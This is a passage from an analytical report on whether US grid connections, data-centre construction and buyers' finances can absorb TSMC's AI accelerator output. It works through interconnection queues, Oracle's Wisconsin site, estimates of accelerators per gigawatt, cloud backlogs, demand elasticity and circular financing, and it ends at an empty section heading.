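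Engineers then test the request on a model of the grid, including what happens when equipment fails. Suppose two lines feed an area, each can carry 800 megawatts, and the area already uses 600. A data centre that needs 400 megawatts would raise the total to 1,000, which the two lines can carry together. But if one line failed, the other would be overloaded, so the utility would have to build a third line or strengthen the existing ones before connecting the data centre.

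The answer also depends on who else is connecting nearby. If a utility studies requests one at a time, each new request can change the results of the previous study. Texas therefore approved a process in June 2026 for studying projects in groups, starting with a group called Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*).

The next step is a contract that settles who pays for the new equipment. INL found that many states now make customers pay for at least 60 to 85 percent of the power they contract for. With an 80 percent minimum, a data centre that reserves 1,000 megawatts but uses only 300 still pays for 800. The rule protects other customers if the data centre never uses all the power it reserved.

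The utility may also need a regulator's permission for a long power line. It has to order transformers, which change the voltage between the long-distance lines and the site. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at about 128 weeks in 2025. After building and testing the substation, the utility switches the site on, often in stages.

A data centre with a grid connection still needs power plants to supply it, and new plants have to queue for their own connections. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that plants completed between 2018 and 2024 typically took more than four years from connection request to operation, compared with less than two for those built between 2000 and 2007. Only about 13 percent of the capacity that requested a connection between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024.

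### How long are the queues?

Texas has the longest list of requests to connect to the grid. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had 438 gigawatts waiting in June 2026, almost 90 percent of it for data centres. By August the total was about 474 gigawatts, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). That is more than five times the state's 2023 peak demand of about 86 gigawatts, so most of these projects can't be real, at least on the dates given.

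On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data-centre connections to the ERCOT grid until an audit is complete. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data-centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

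Some of the demand is solid. CenterPoint, the utility that serves Houston, said in July that 14 gigawatts of projects in its area would probably qualify for Batch Zero. It expected demand on its network to grow by half by the end of 2029 (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*).

The mid-Atlantic grid operator, PJM, covers 13 states, including Virginia. Virginia's main utility, Dominion, said in 2024 that the largest new data centres might wait up to seven years for a connection. By September 2025, Dominion had about 47 gigawatts of data-centre projects at some stage of contract. PJM is also running short of power plants. In its December 2025 auction for the year starting in June 2027, it bought 6.6 gigawatts less than it needed for its usual safety margin.

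The Midwest has no comparable total, because developers apply to individual utilities. American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the high-voltage lines in eastern Wisconsin, plans more than $2 billion of new equipment, mostly in response to requests from the utility We Energies. According to WisBusiness' *Data center critics alarmed by ATC's plans*, ATC says it must serve every request it receives, but one $423 million project would have been necessary anyway.

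| Region | Data-centre power waiting | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Most of 474 GW of requests, August 2026 | New connections paused during the audit |
| Mid-Atlantic | About 47 GW at Dominion alone, September 2025 | Up to seven years for the largest sites in Virginia |
| Midwest | No regional total; 1.3 GW at Oracle's Wisconsin site, possibly 3.5 GW later | Three years or more at that site |

Data-centre requests for power shrink quickly when they cost money. In Ohio, requests to the utility AEP fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13 after regulators approved a rule making data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the power they requested, for up to 12 years. The requests that disappeared may have been duplicates of the kind Jefferies warned about. Chip orders can be inflated in the same way, but chip designers don't have to commit to 12 years of payments.

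### Oracle's site in Wisconsin

Oracle's dispute in Wisconsin shows how a data centre can be on schedule and still have no way to run its chips. In October 2025, Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Vantage announced a campus called Lighthouse in Port Washington, with four data centres and nearly a gigawatt of computing capacity. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it would cost more than $15 billion.

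The campus needs a high-voltage line about 100 miles long. ATC applied to the state's Public Service Commission in September 2025, hoping to start work by May 2026 and supply the site reliably by December 2027. In December 2025 the commission accepted the application as complete, which started the legal time limit for a decision. But ATC kept changing the plan, with new routes and temporary lines to avoid outages during construction. A commission official said he couldn't recall another case with so many revisions, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board* (2026).

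On 6 August 2026 all three commissioners voted to withdraw their acceptance, so ATC had to start again. ATC said this had never happened in the commission's 95-year history. The commissioners said that no one should take the vote as a rejection of the line (Tomich, 2026, *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over*). ServerNews nevertheless cited the site in its article about TSMC's "scouts" as an example of a data centre that people did not want to connect to the grid.

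Both sides had a reasonable case. A judge found that the scattered changes unreasonably burdened the public and the commission's staff. Landowners needed to know where the line would go, because ATC's preferred route would cut a 250-foot-wide path through one man's 70 acres, according to E&E News' *Data center ‘extension cord’ draws landowners’ ire*. ATC called its changes routine and pointed out that the commission had approved a solar farm whose developer moved an entire substation at the last minute.

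ATC had applied again by 15 September, according to *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center* (Kiefer, 2026). The new plan costs $2.48 billion to $2.72 billion, up from about $1.3 billion in the first application. Most of the increase seems to come from a $1.1 billion system to steady the grid when the data centre's demand rises and falls suddenly. Without that system, the plan would cost $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion. ATC says Oracle will pay for the system, but federal regulators will decide who pays, according to *Reworked Port Washington Transmission Line Could Be Wisconsin’s Costliest Ever* (Schulz, 2026).

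The research firm Aterio has published three scenarios for the site, which 张 summarises:

| Scenario | First power | Full 1.3 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| Base case | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| Delayed | June 2028 | April 2029 |

The first stage of Oracle's Project Lighthouse is 310 megawatts, less than a quarter of the 1.3-gigawatt total, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Why Oracle's 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029*.

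The delayed scenario looks more likely than the base case. The commission has taken about 356 days to decide on similar lines after receiving a complete application. If it accepted the new application in October 2026, it would decide in October 2027. ATC originally allowed about 19 months for construction, which would bring full power in May 2029. The base case would require ATC to build the line in about a year.

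Oracle has also challenged a Wisconsin rule that requires large power users with weak credit ratings to provide guarantees. Oracle said these could cost it $100 million a year. It sued in July after regulators refused to relax the rule (Kiefer, 2026, *Wisconsin Regulators Refuse To Loosen Data Center Rules, Oracle Files Lawsuit*), but dropped the case in August (Kiefer, 2026, *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules*).

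In October We Energies proposed to supply the site from the Point Beach nuclear plant, farther north on Lake Michigan (Kiefer, 2026, *We Energies strikes deal to power Oracle data center with nuclear energy*). The plant would provide the electricity, but Oracle still needs the line to receive it.

Builders had meanwhile finished the frames of two of the four buildings. If TSMC's staff had visited Port Washington in October, they would have seen steady progress, but they could have learned about the missing power line only by asking or by reading the commission's files.

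### Ways round the queue

Developers will pay a lot to avoid waiting, because electricity is a small part of what an AI data centre costs. On the October 2025 call, Krish Sankar of TD Cowen asked Wei how much revenue TSMC would get from a gigawatt of AI data centres. According to TSMC's transcript, Wei replied that customers estimated a gigawatt needed about $50 billion of investment. He wouldn't say how much of that would be spent on TSMC's wafers.

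It fits the Wisconsin numbers if the $15 billion there mainly covers the buildings and their power and cooling systems, and the computers cost roughly another $35 billion. If those computers last five years, leaving them unused wastes about $580 million a month.

The most common way to cope with a shortage of grid power is to generate electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran its first large data centre in Memphis partly on mobile turbines before the grid could supply enough. But turbines are also scarce, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, said in December 2025 that it had nearly sold out its production through 2029. On-site plants also need gas pipelines and pollution permits, both of which have delayed Oracle's site in New Mexico.

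A site that relies only on its own turbines needs spares. Suppose it needs 1 gigawatt from 100-megawatt turbines, each of which works 95 percent of the time. Ten turbines would all be working only 60 percent of the time, but with 13, at least ten would be working 99.7 percent of the time. At $2,000 per kilowatt, the 13 turbines would cost $2.6 billion, only about 5 percent of the $50 billion total, so cost is less of an obstacle than delivery times and permits.

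Batteries arrive faster but only store electricity. Running a 1-gigawatt site for four hours would take 4 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which might cost about $1 billion. They could run the site through a hot evening when the grid is short of power, but they couldn't replace a missing power line.

This makes batteries most useful to a data centre that agrees to use less power at peak times. A 2025 Duke University study estimated that US grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25 percent over the year. The estimate assumes that local lines can carry the power, but often they can't.

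Cutting computing work without disrupting customers is harder than switching on a battery. In a trial in Phoenix, software from the start-up Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 Nvidia GPUs by a quarter for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* describes the trial, which involved Oracle and the local utility. Emerald's chief executive told Blum (2026) that critical tasks kept running at full performance. But Emerald sells the software, Nvidia has invested in Emerald, and the trial was very small compared with a site that has hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

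Similarly, a 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator disconnect large new users remotely in an emergency. Developers elsewhere are also turning to flexible electricity use and to technologies they once thought too unwieldy, according to Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*.

### How many accelerators can a gigawatt run?

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack with 72 accelerators, plus CPUs and network switches. The equipment maker Schneider Electric worked with Nvidia to design a data-centre layout for it, which allows up to 142 kilowatts per rack. HPE specifies 132 kilowatts for the previous version, the GB200.

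Suppose a site can draw 1 gigawatt in all and has a peak PUE of 1.2, the ratio Epoch assumes for the most efficient companies. Suppose also that a tenth of its computing power goes to storage, ordinary servers and the network between racks. Then

accelerators = 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.2 × 0.9 ÷ 142 kW × 72 ≈ 380,000

| Assumptions | Accelerators per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| PUE 1.2, nothing but GB300 racks | 420,000 |
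| PUE 1.2, a tenth for other equipment | 380,000 |
| PUE 1.4, a tenth for other equipment | 330,000 |
| PUE 1.2, a tenth for other equipment, 200 kW racks | 270,000 |

The last row is a guess at Nvidia's following generation, Vera Rubin. Industry reports before its launch said a Rubin rack would draw between 190 and 230 kilowatts. Each new generation of accelerators does much more work, but a gigawatt can power fewer of them.

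OpenAI's campus in Abilene is a useful check. Its eight buildings have about 50,000 accelerators each and a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, or about 333,000 accelerators per gigawatt. By the same method, the Wisconsin site's 902 megawatts of computing power would run about 410,000 GB300 accelerators.

### Chips made and power available

In October 2025 Jensen Huang said Nvidia expected to ship 20 million GPUs of its Blackwell and Rubin generations by the end of 2026, of which it had already shipped 6 million. He was counting the two large chips in each accelerator separately, so the remaining 14 million GPUs equal 7 million accelerators. If Nvidia ships them evenly over five quarters, 5.6 million will ship in 2026. The actual number is probably higher, since TSMC's revenue has grown much faster than it forecast in January.

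The table below converts this into US power demand. It uses rough assumptions for other designers' chips, such as Google's TPUs, and for the share of chips that go abroad. Some new chips replace old ones and use the power that the old ones used.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia accelerators made in 2026 | 5.6 million | 6.3 million | 7 million |
| Power for each, with cooling and other equipment | 2.4 kW | 2.6 kW | 3.1 kW |
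| Extra power for other designers' chips | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Share installed in the US | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| Share replacing older chips | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| New US power needed for 2026 output | 8 GW | 13 GW | 23 GW |
| Growth in 2027 | 30% | 45% | 57% |
| New US power needed for 2027 output | 10 GW | 19 GW | 36 GW |

The high growth rate is close to TSMC's forecast for its AI accelerator revenue. Power demand probably grows more slowly than revenue, because chip prices are rising too.

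A chip also takes about half a year to get from the fab to a working rack. If output grows by 45 percent a year, this delay lowers the middle estimates to about 11 gigawatts switched on in 2026 and 16 in 2027.

Jefferies counted 12 gigawatts of US data centre capacity under construction for 2026 and thought the industry could open 15 to 20 gigawatts in a good year. The industry opened 8.9 gigawatts in 2025. If a fifth of new capacity goes to ordinary computing, AI chips would get about 7 to 10 gigawatts in 2026 and 12 to 16 in 2027.

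At the middle estimate, the US would be 1 to 4 gigawatts short in 2026 and up to 4 short in 2027. A shortage of 4 gigawatts would leave about 1.5 million accelerators without power. Under the low assumptions, the US would have power to spare in 2027. Under the high assumptions, the shortage would be very large, but for that to happen every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction.

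The middle estimate of the shortage may be too high. At $35 billion per gigawatt, 4 gigawatts of idle computers would be worth $140 billion, which should be obvious in companies' accounts. Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that public counts miss a lot of construction, and companies can fit some new accelerators into older halls. The calculation shows that TSMC's output is not small compared with what the US grid can connect, but it can't prove that every chip will have power.

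It also gives a rough answer to Sankar's question. AI accelerators brought TSMC about $22 billion in 2025 and, at the forecast growth rate, will bring in about $34 billion in 2026. The middle case implies about 22 gigawatts of new accelerators worldwide, so TSMC would earn roughly $1.5 billion per gigawatt, or 3 percent of the $50 billion. A late power line costs the data centre's owner much more than it costs TSMC, unless the delay makes the owner cut its next order.

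### Are chips waiting for power?

The clearest evidence comes from Microsoft. In a podcast interview published around the start of November 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a company that couldn't build fast enough near a source of power could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He said this was his problem at the time, not the supply of chips. He lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power and cooling. He didn't say how many chips were waiting, or how much of the shortage of shells was due to power rather than construction.

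Other companies described similar problems that autumn. Amazon complained to regulators in Oregon that the utility PacifiCorp had not supplied the power it promised for several data centres. Bloomberg reported that two new buildings in Santa Clara, California, might stand empty for years because the city's utility couldn't yet supply them with power. CoreWeave cut its 2025 capital spending plan from at least $20 billion to $12–14 billion after a builder delivered data centres late.

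CoreWeave's case is closest to what TSMC fears. The company could affect its suppliers without stockpiling unused chips, because it could postpone spending until the buildings were ready. Counting idle chips therefore misses part of the problem, since buyers who react early enough to a power shortage will place smaller orders.

In 2026 Wei instead said that the cloud providers had secured their power and wanted more chips. Oracle is an exception, with two sites short of power. It did not respond publicly to Aterio's forecast.

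The power problem may remain despite these statements. Nadella was speaking to the public and had no obvious reason to invent a stock of idle chips, whereas a provider talking to TSMC knows that admitting to idle chips could reduce its wafer allocation. But a company of Microsoft's size could also have finished many of the buildings it lacked within a year. Cloud providers do not publish how many accelerators they have in storage, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change is real.

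### Can power and chips both be the limit?

In June, Yu (2026) argued in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* that the concern had moved from whether enough electricity existed to whether it could arrive on time. TSMC takes almost the opposite view, saying that demand for chips still exceeds supply even after it allows for late construction and limited power.

Both can be right, because one company may have spare power while another has spare chips. Suppose one cloud provider has power for 100,000 accelerators and another has power for 40,000, and each receives 70,000. Together they have enough power for all 140,000 chips, but only 110,000 can run. The first company can't get enough chips, and the second can't get enough power.

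The second company could sell its 30,000 spare accelerators to the first, which is easier with Nvidia's GPUs than with custom chips. Power would limit TSMC's total sales only if no company with spare power were left to take the chips that others couldn't use.

Location can have the same effect within a single company. The company might have spare power in Indiana but racks already installed in Texas, or its customers might need a data centre in a particular region, for example to keep delays short.

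Chip supply could be the tighter limit in 2026 and 2027, and power later, just as TSMC's new fabs reach full output. TSMC's 2026 spending won't add much supply until 2028 and 2029, and until then its existing fabs limit how many accelerators anyone can install. The owners of many of the data centres that will use those accelerators arranged their power years ago. But a developer that asks for a large connection in Virginia in late 2026 may not get it until 2033.

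A power shortage wouldn't reduce demand for all of TSMC's chips equally. A company that can't get another gigawatt has to do more computing with the power it has, which is a strong reason to buy the most efficient chips and replace old ones early. TSMC says its 2-nanometre process uses 25 to 30 percent less power than 3-nanometre at the same speed. If a whole data centre could save that much, the same power would run 33 to 43 percent more computing. The real gain is smaller because memory, networks and cooling also use power, but a shortage would still help TSMC sell wafers from its newest fabs while hurting demand for wafers from older ones.

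## Will the chips be used, and can the buyers pay for them?

In autumn 2026 cloud providers still had more demand for computing than they could serve, so most of the chips TSMC was making will probably be used once they have power. The buyers' ability to pay is less certain. The four largest cloud providers now spend almost all the cash their businesses bring in, and much of their growth comes from a few AI companies that depend on investors.

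### Signs of scarcity

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts on 28 October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft also cut its 2026 capital spending plan from $175 billion to $170 billion. It blamed other companies for delivering data-centre capacity late (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The cut was therefore another sign of slow construction, and Microsoft didn't attribute it to weak demand.

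Rental prices are useful evidence because they don't depend on what a cloud provider chooses to tell its investors or TSMC. The price of renting an older accelerator normally falls as better ones arrive. Amazon cut its prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, by about 44 percent in June 2025. But SemiAnalysis found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract then rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserving some of its Nvidia servers for short periods by about 15 percent.

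People probably wouldn't pay more for a four-year-old chip unless they had work for it, though some may have signed contracts early because they feared a shortage. These prices are also from early 2026. TSMC's quarterly revenue from high-performance computing grew by about 45 percent between the first and third quarters, so the market has since had to absorb many more chips.

Direct measurements of use are rare, and "utilisation" can mean several things. A customer may rent a chip and leave it idle, and a busy chip may spend much of its time waiting for data. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, it got 38 to 43 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum speed, which is a good result for a training run of that size.

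Chips that answer users' requests can be used much less efficiently. *Aegaeon* (2025), a paper from Peking University and Alibaba, found that 17.7 percent of the GPUs in one of Alibaba's AI services handled only 1.35 percent of the requests, because each rarely used model had its own chips. Letting models share chips reduced the number needed for a group of models from 1,192 to 213.

Chips can therefore be in short supply even while much of their capacity is wasted. Raising utilisation from 40 to 50 percent gives a cloud provider as much extra computing as buying 25 percent more chips. Scarcity gives providers a strong reason to try this, but the large ones do not publish figures that would show how much more they could improve.

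### Signed contracts and paid use

Cloud providers also point to their backlogs, the value of services customers have agreed to buy but not yet received. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* gives a commercial backlog of $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73 percent in a year. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives a backlog of $567.7 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Roughly four-fifths of the year's growth in Microsoft's backlog came in a single quarter, when OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The backlog rose from about $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion three months later. In January Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of the total, so that share of the backlog depends on OpenAI's ability to pay.

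A customer may pay for computing it does not use. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, or about $570 million a month, however much computing it uses. If Anthropic needed only half of the computing, Microsoft would still receive the money and its accounts would look the same, but Anthropic would have little reason to sign another contract.

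Companies also sign long contracts to secure their place in a queue, much as chip buyers exaggerate their orders in a shortage, and the plans behind those contracts can change. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't show that OpenAI cut its plans by more than half, but a supplier that had relied on the first figure would have had to reconsider its own plans.

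Money that customers have already paid is better evidence. Companies spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures cited in Haranas (2026), *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*.

| Cloud business | Revenue, Q3 2026 (US$ billion) | Growth in a year | Operating income (US$ billion) |
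|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 33.2 | 48% | Not published |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 |

Some of this revenue isn't for computing that anyone used. In *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, Haranas (2026) reports that Google now sells complete systems built around its TPUs and that its cloud chief called them "a meaningful contributor" to growth. A TPU system adds to Google's sales even if the buyer has no site with power to run it. Payments under contracts like Anthropic's count as cloud revenue too.

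Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Herrera writes that Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had 30 million paying users by the summer, up from 20 million one quarter before. The twelvefold rise in Anthropic's revenue is the best public evidence that people will pay for what the chips do. Some of these customers may be experimenting and could stop, but a rise that large is hard to explain by experiments alone.

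### What if AI needs fewer chips?

Growing use doesn't guarantee growing demand for chips, because AI keeps getting more efficient. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

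If the whole 13-fold fall came from needing less computing, a job that kept 13 chips busy one year would need only one the next. To keep the same number of chips busy, AI use would have to grow 13-fold in that year, or about 24 percent a month. If it grew fivefold, more than 60 percent of the chips would be idle.

But part of the fall comes from elsewhere. The price of a task has three parts:

price per task = computing per task × cost of a unit of computing × markup

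Smaller models and better software reduce the first part. Newer chips, which do more work per dollar, reduce the second, as do cheaper electricity and loans. Competition between AI companies reduces the third. If an AI company cuts its price from three times its costs to one and a half times, its customers pay half as much for a task that needs just as many chips.

Suppose that in one year the markup halves and the cost of a unit of computing falls by a factor of 1.4. Then computing per task has fallen by a factor of 13 ÷ (2 × 1.4), or about 4.6, and use has to grow 4.6-fold to keep the total amount of computing level. If the cheaper computing comes from faster chips, fewer chips can do the same work, so TSMC needs use to grow 6.5-fold to keep the number of chips level.

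The answer also depends on how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made it worthwhile to use steam power for more things. Economists measure this response with a number called elasticity. If the elasticity of demand for AI is e, a 13-fold fall in price multiplies use by 13 to the power e. The table again assumes that the whole fall in price comes from needing fewer chips.

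| Elasticity | Growth in use | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.8-fold | 40% fewer |
| 1.0 | 13-fold | No change |
| 1.2 | 22-fold | 67% more |

Whether chip demand collapses or booms depends on a small difference in elasticity. TSMC forecasts that revenue from AI accelerators will grow by a percentage in the mid-to-high 50s each year, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.18 if chip prices stay the same. Nobody has measured the elasticity precisely enough to distinguish 1.18 from 0.9.

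Growth in use has been in the right range. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about 50 times as many as a year earlier. By October 2025 it was processing 1.3 quadrillion a month, so growth had slowed to roughly 7- to 11-fold a year. Tokens are an imperfect measure of use, because newer models often write thousands of them to work through a problem before answering.

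That also points to a weakness in the efficiency argument. Epoch's estimate is for a fixed level of performance, but customers move on to more demanding tasks. A company that used AI to sort emails in 2025 may use it to write software in 2026, which takes far more computing. The savings on the old task then cover a small part of what the new one needs.

Some of the largest buyers expect AI to become more efficient and still want more chips. According to Fitzgerald, Meta expects the cost of running its Muse AI to fall to less than a tenth of its current level within a year, yet in October it raised the lower end of its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion. Investors have been wrong before to expect efficiency to reduce demand for chips. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released an unusually efficient model. Nvidia's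 data-centre revenue was $35.6 billion in the quarter that ended that month. It was $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Chip Executives Expect AI Demand to Hold Amid Nvidia Inquiry* (2026).

The argument could still prove right later. AI use can grow 13-fold a year while few people use AI for anything demanding, but that growth rate can't last indefinitely, and nobody knows when efficiency gains will slow.

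### Can the largest buyers afford it?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald calculates that their spending plans for the full year total $720–740 billion.

| Company | Capital spending, Q3 2026 (US$ billion) | Plan for 2026 (US$ billion) | Free cash flow |
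|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | about 220 | −$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 | −$9.1 billion in Q3 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 170 | Expected in July to stay positive through June 2027 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 | Negative in Q3 |

Free cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in, called operating cash flow, minus its capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald's quarterly figures imply that their capital spending in those 12 months was about $640 billion, so their operating cash flow must have been around $700 billion, and they spent about nine-tenths of it on building. These figures may be a little too high, because Fitzgerald counts some leased equipment as capital spending.

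The four companies intend to spend more in 2027. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet said its spending would "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely. If they spend that much and their operating cash flow rises by 20 percent to $840 billion, they would be $160 billion short. They would have to use their savings, cut dividends and share buybacks, or borrow.

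It is hard to say how much of the spending is already borrowed, because a company with both profits and bonds doesn't say which of them paid for its chips. At Amazon, at least $42.4 billion over 12 months had to come from borrowing, savings or other sources outside its normal business, equal to about a fifth of its planned spending for 2026. Bank of America counted $121 billion of new bonds from these four companies and Oracle between January and November 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. The $121 billion would have paid for about a quarter of the four companies' capital spending at the time.

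Some of the debt is on other companies' books. Meta owns 20 percent of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Its partners must provide the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will pay rent once the sites open in 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has promised up to $98.5 billion to support other companies' data centres and power equipment, according to Rijo. If a tenant stops paying, Alphabet may have to pay instead. Such a guarantee costs little while demand is strong, but Alphabet would have to pay when it had the most spare computing power.

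The cash comes largely from older businesses. Google's search revenue grew by 12 percent in the third quarter, down from 17 percent in the second and 19 percent in the first. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the next day, even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Chittum quotes an analyst's worry that AI is taking business away from search. If so, AI is weakening the business that pays for Alphabet's investment in it.

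Still, these companies can afford a bad year. They have good credit and profitable cloud businesses, and they could cut spending within a few quarters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan." The bigger risk for TSMC is that they will decide to build less, rather than that they will fail to pay.

### Buyers that need other people's money

Anthropic's filing of 2 November listed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of sales at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. Alphabet's purchase commitments are slightly larger, at $924 billion, but equal less than two years of its sales.

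Herrera gives a lower figure for Anthropic, at least $389.9 billion of computing from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX's AI division and others. That figure came from the prospectus Anthropic published a week earlier. The larger figure may cover more kinds of spending or include newer deals.

Whether Anthropic can pay depends on its growth. If it has to pay the $895 billion evenly over eight years and can afford to spend 60 percent of its revenue on these commitments, it needs about $186 billion of revenue a year, 2.7 times its current revenue. Its revenue grew about 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second. At 47 percent a quarter, it would reach $186 billion a year in less than nine months. At 10 percent a quarter, it would take more than two and a half years, and Anthropic would have to raise tens of billions of dollars in the meantime.

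Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, small for a company of its size, and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It can also raise money from investors, and the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that its share sale on 19 November was worth about $81 billion. But that is only 9 percent of the commitments, and most of an AI company's customers can leave much sooner than the company can get out of a contract that runs until 2033.

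OpenAI has made similar promises, and Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) describes a slowdown in its revenue growth. Revenue is still growing, but OpenAI signed its contracts expecting very fast growth to continue.

Microsoft would feel the effects first. About 11 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, or $10 billion, came from its dealings with OpenAI, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That equals 30 percent of Azure's revenue, although some of it is a share of OpenAI's own sales and not a payment for computing. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June. This debt equals about 65 days of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI, which is not unusual between large companies but is worth watching.

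The rich cloud providers' chip orders depend partly on the finances of needier AI companies, because many of the chips are meant to serve OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of these AI companies ran out of money, Microsoft or Amazon could still pay for the chips it had already ordered, but it would probably order fewer afterwards. TSMC has reportedly introduced a limit on customers' credit, but such a limit wouldn't reveal this risk, because the cloud provider's own balance sheet would look fine.

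Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, whose debts set off the share sell-off in October, are more exposed. They borrow to buy accelerators and repay the loans with rent from a few large customers. The problem extends beyond them. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum that month named funding pressure as one of the obstacles to US data centres, along with power, construction and immature technology.

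### When a chip supplier funds its buyers

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer or lends it money, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales rise, but it has funded some of them itself.

In one such deal, announced in November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. If Microsoft spent half of the $30 billion on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would receive $15 billion in sales after investing up to $10 billion. It would also own a stake in Anthropic, which could be worth much more or much less than it paid.

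The deal reflects real demand if Anthropic's customers want the computing. Car makers also lend money to their buyers, and those sales are real. The deal becomes dangerous if Anthropic could not have bought the computing otherwise and can't earn enough from it. Nvidia would then lose both a customer and its investment, and TSMC would have built capacity for orders that Nvidia had partly paid for itself.

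The circular part of this deal now looks small. Nvidia's $10 billion investment is less than two months of Anthropic's revenue and about ten days of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Anthropic's customers already pay it far more each year than its suppliers invested in the deal.

Another arrangement bears more directly on whether chips are used. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had agreed to pay, until April 2032, for any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. CoreWeave could therefore buy Nvidia's chips knowing that Nvidia would rent them if nobody else did. Capacity rented this way would appear in CoreWeave's accounts as paid for.

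Google has done something similar with its own chips. Its backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which it owns a minority stake. The contract is only 3 percent of the backlog. How much of the whole market depends on such deals is harder to tell, because the same dollar can pass through an AI company, a cloud provider and a chip designer, each of which reports it as revenue.

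### What is the Nvidia inquiry about?

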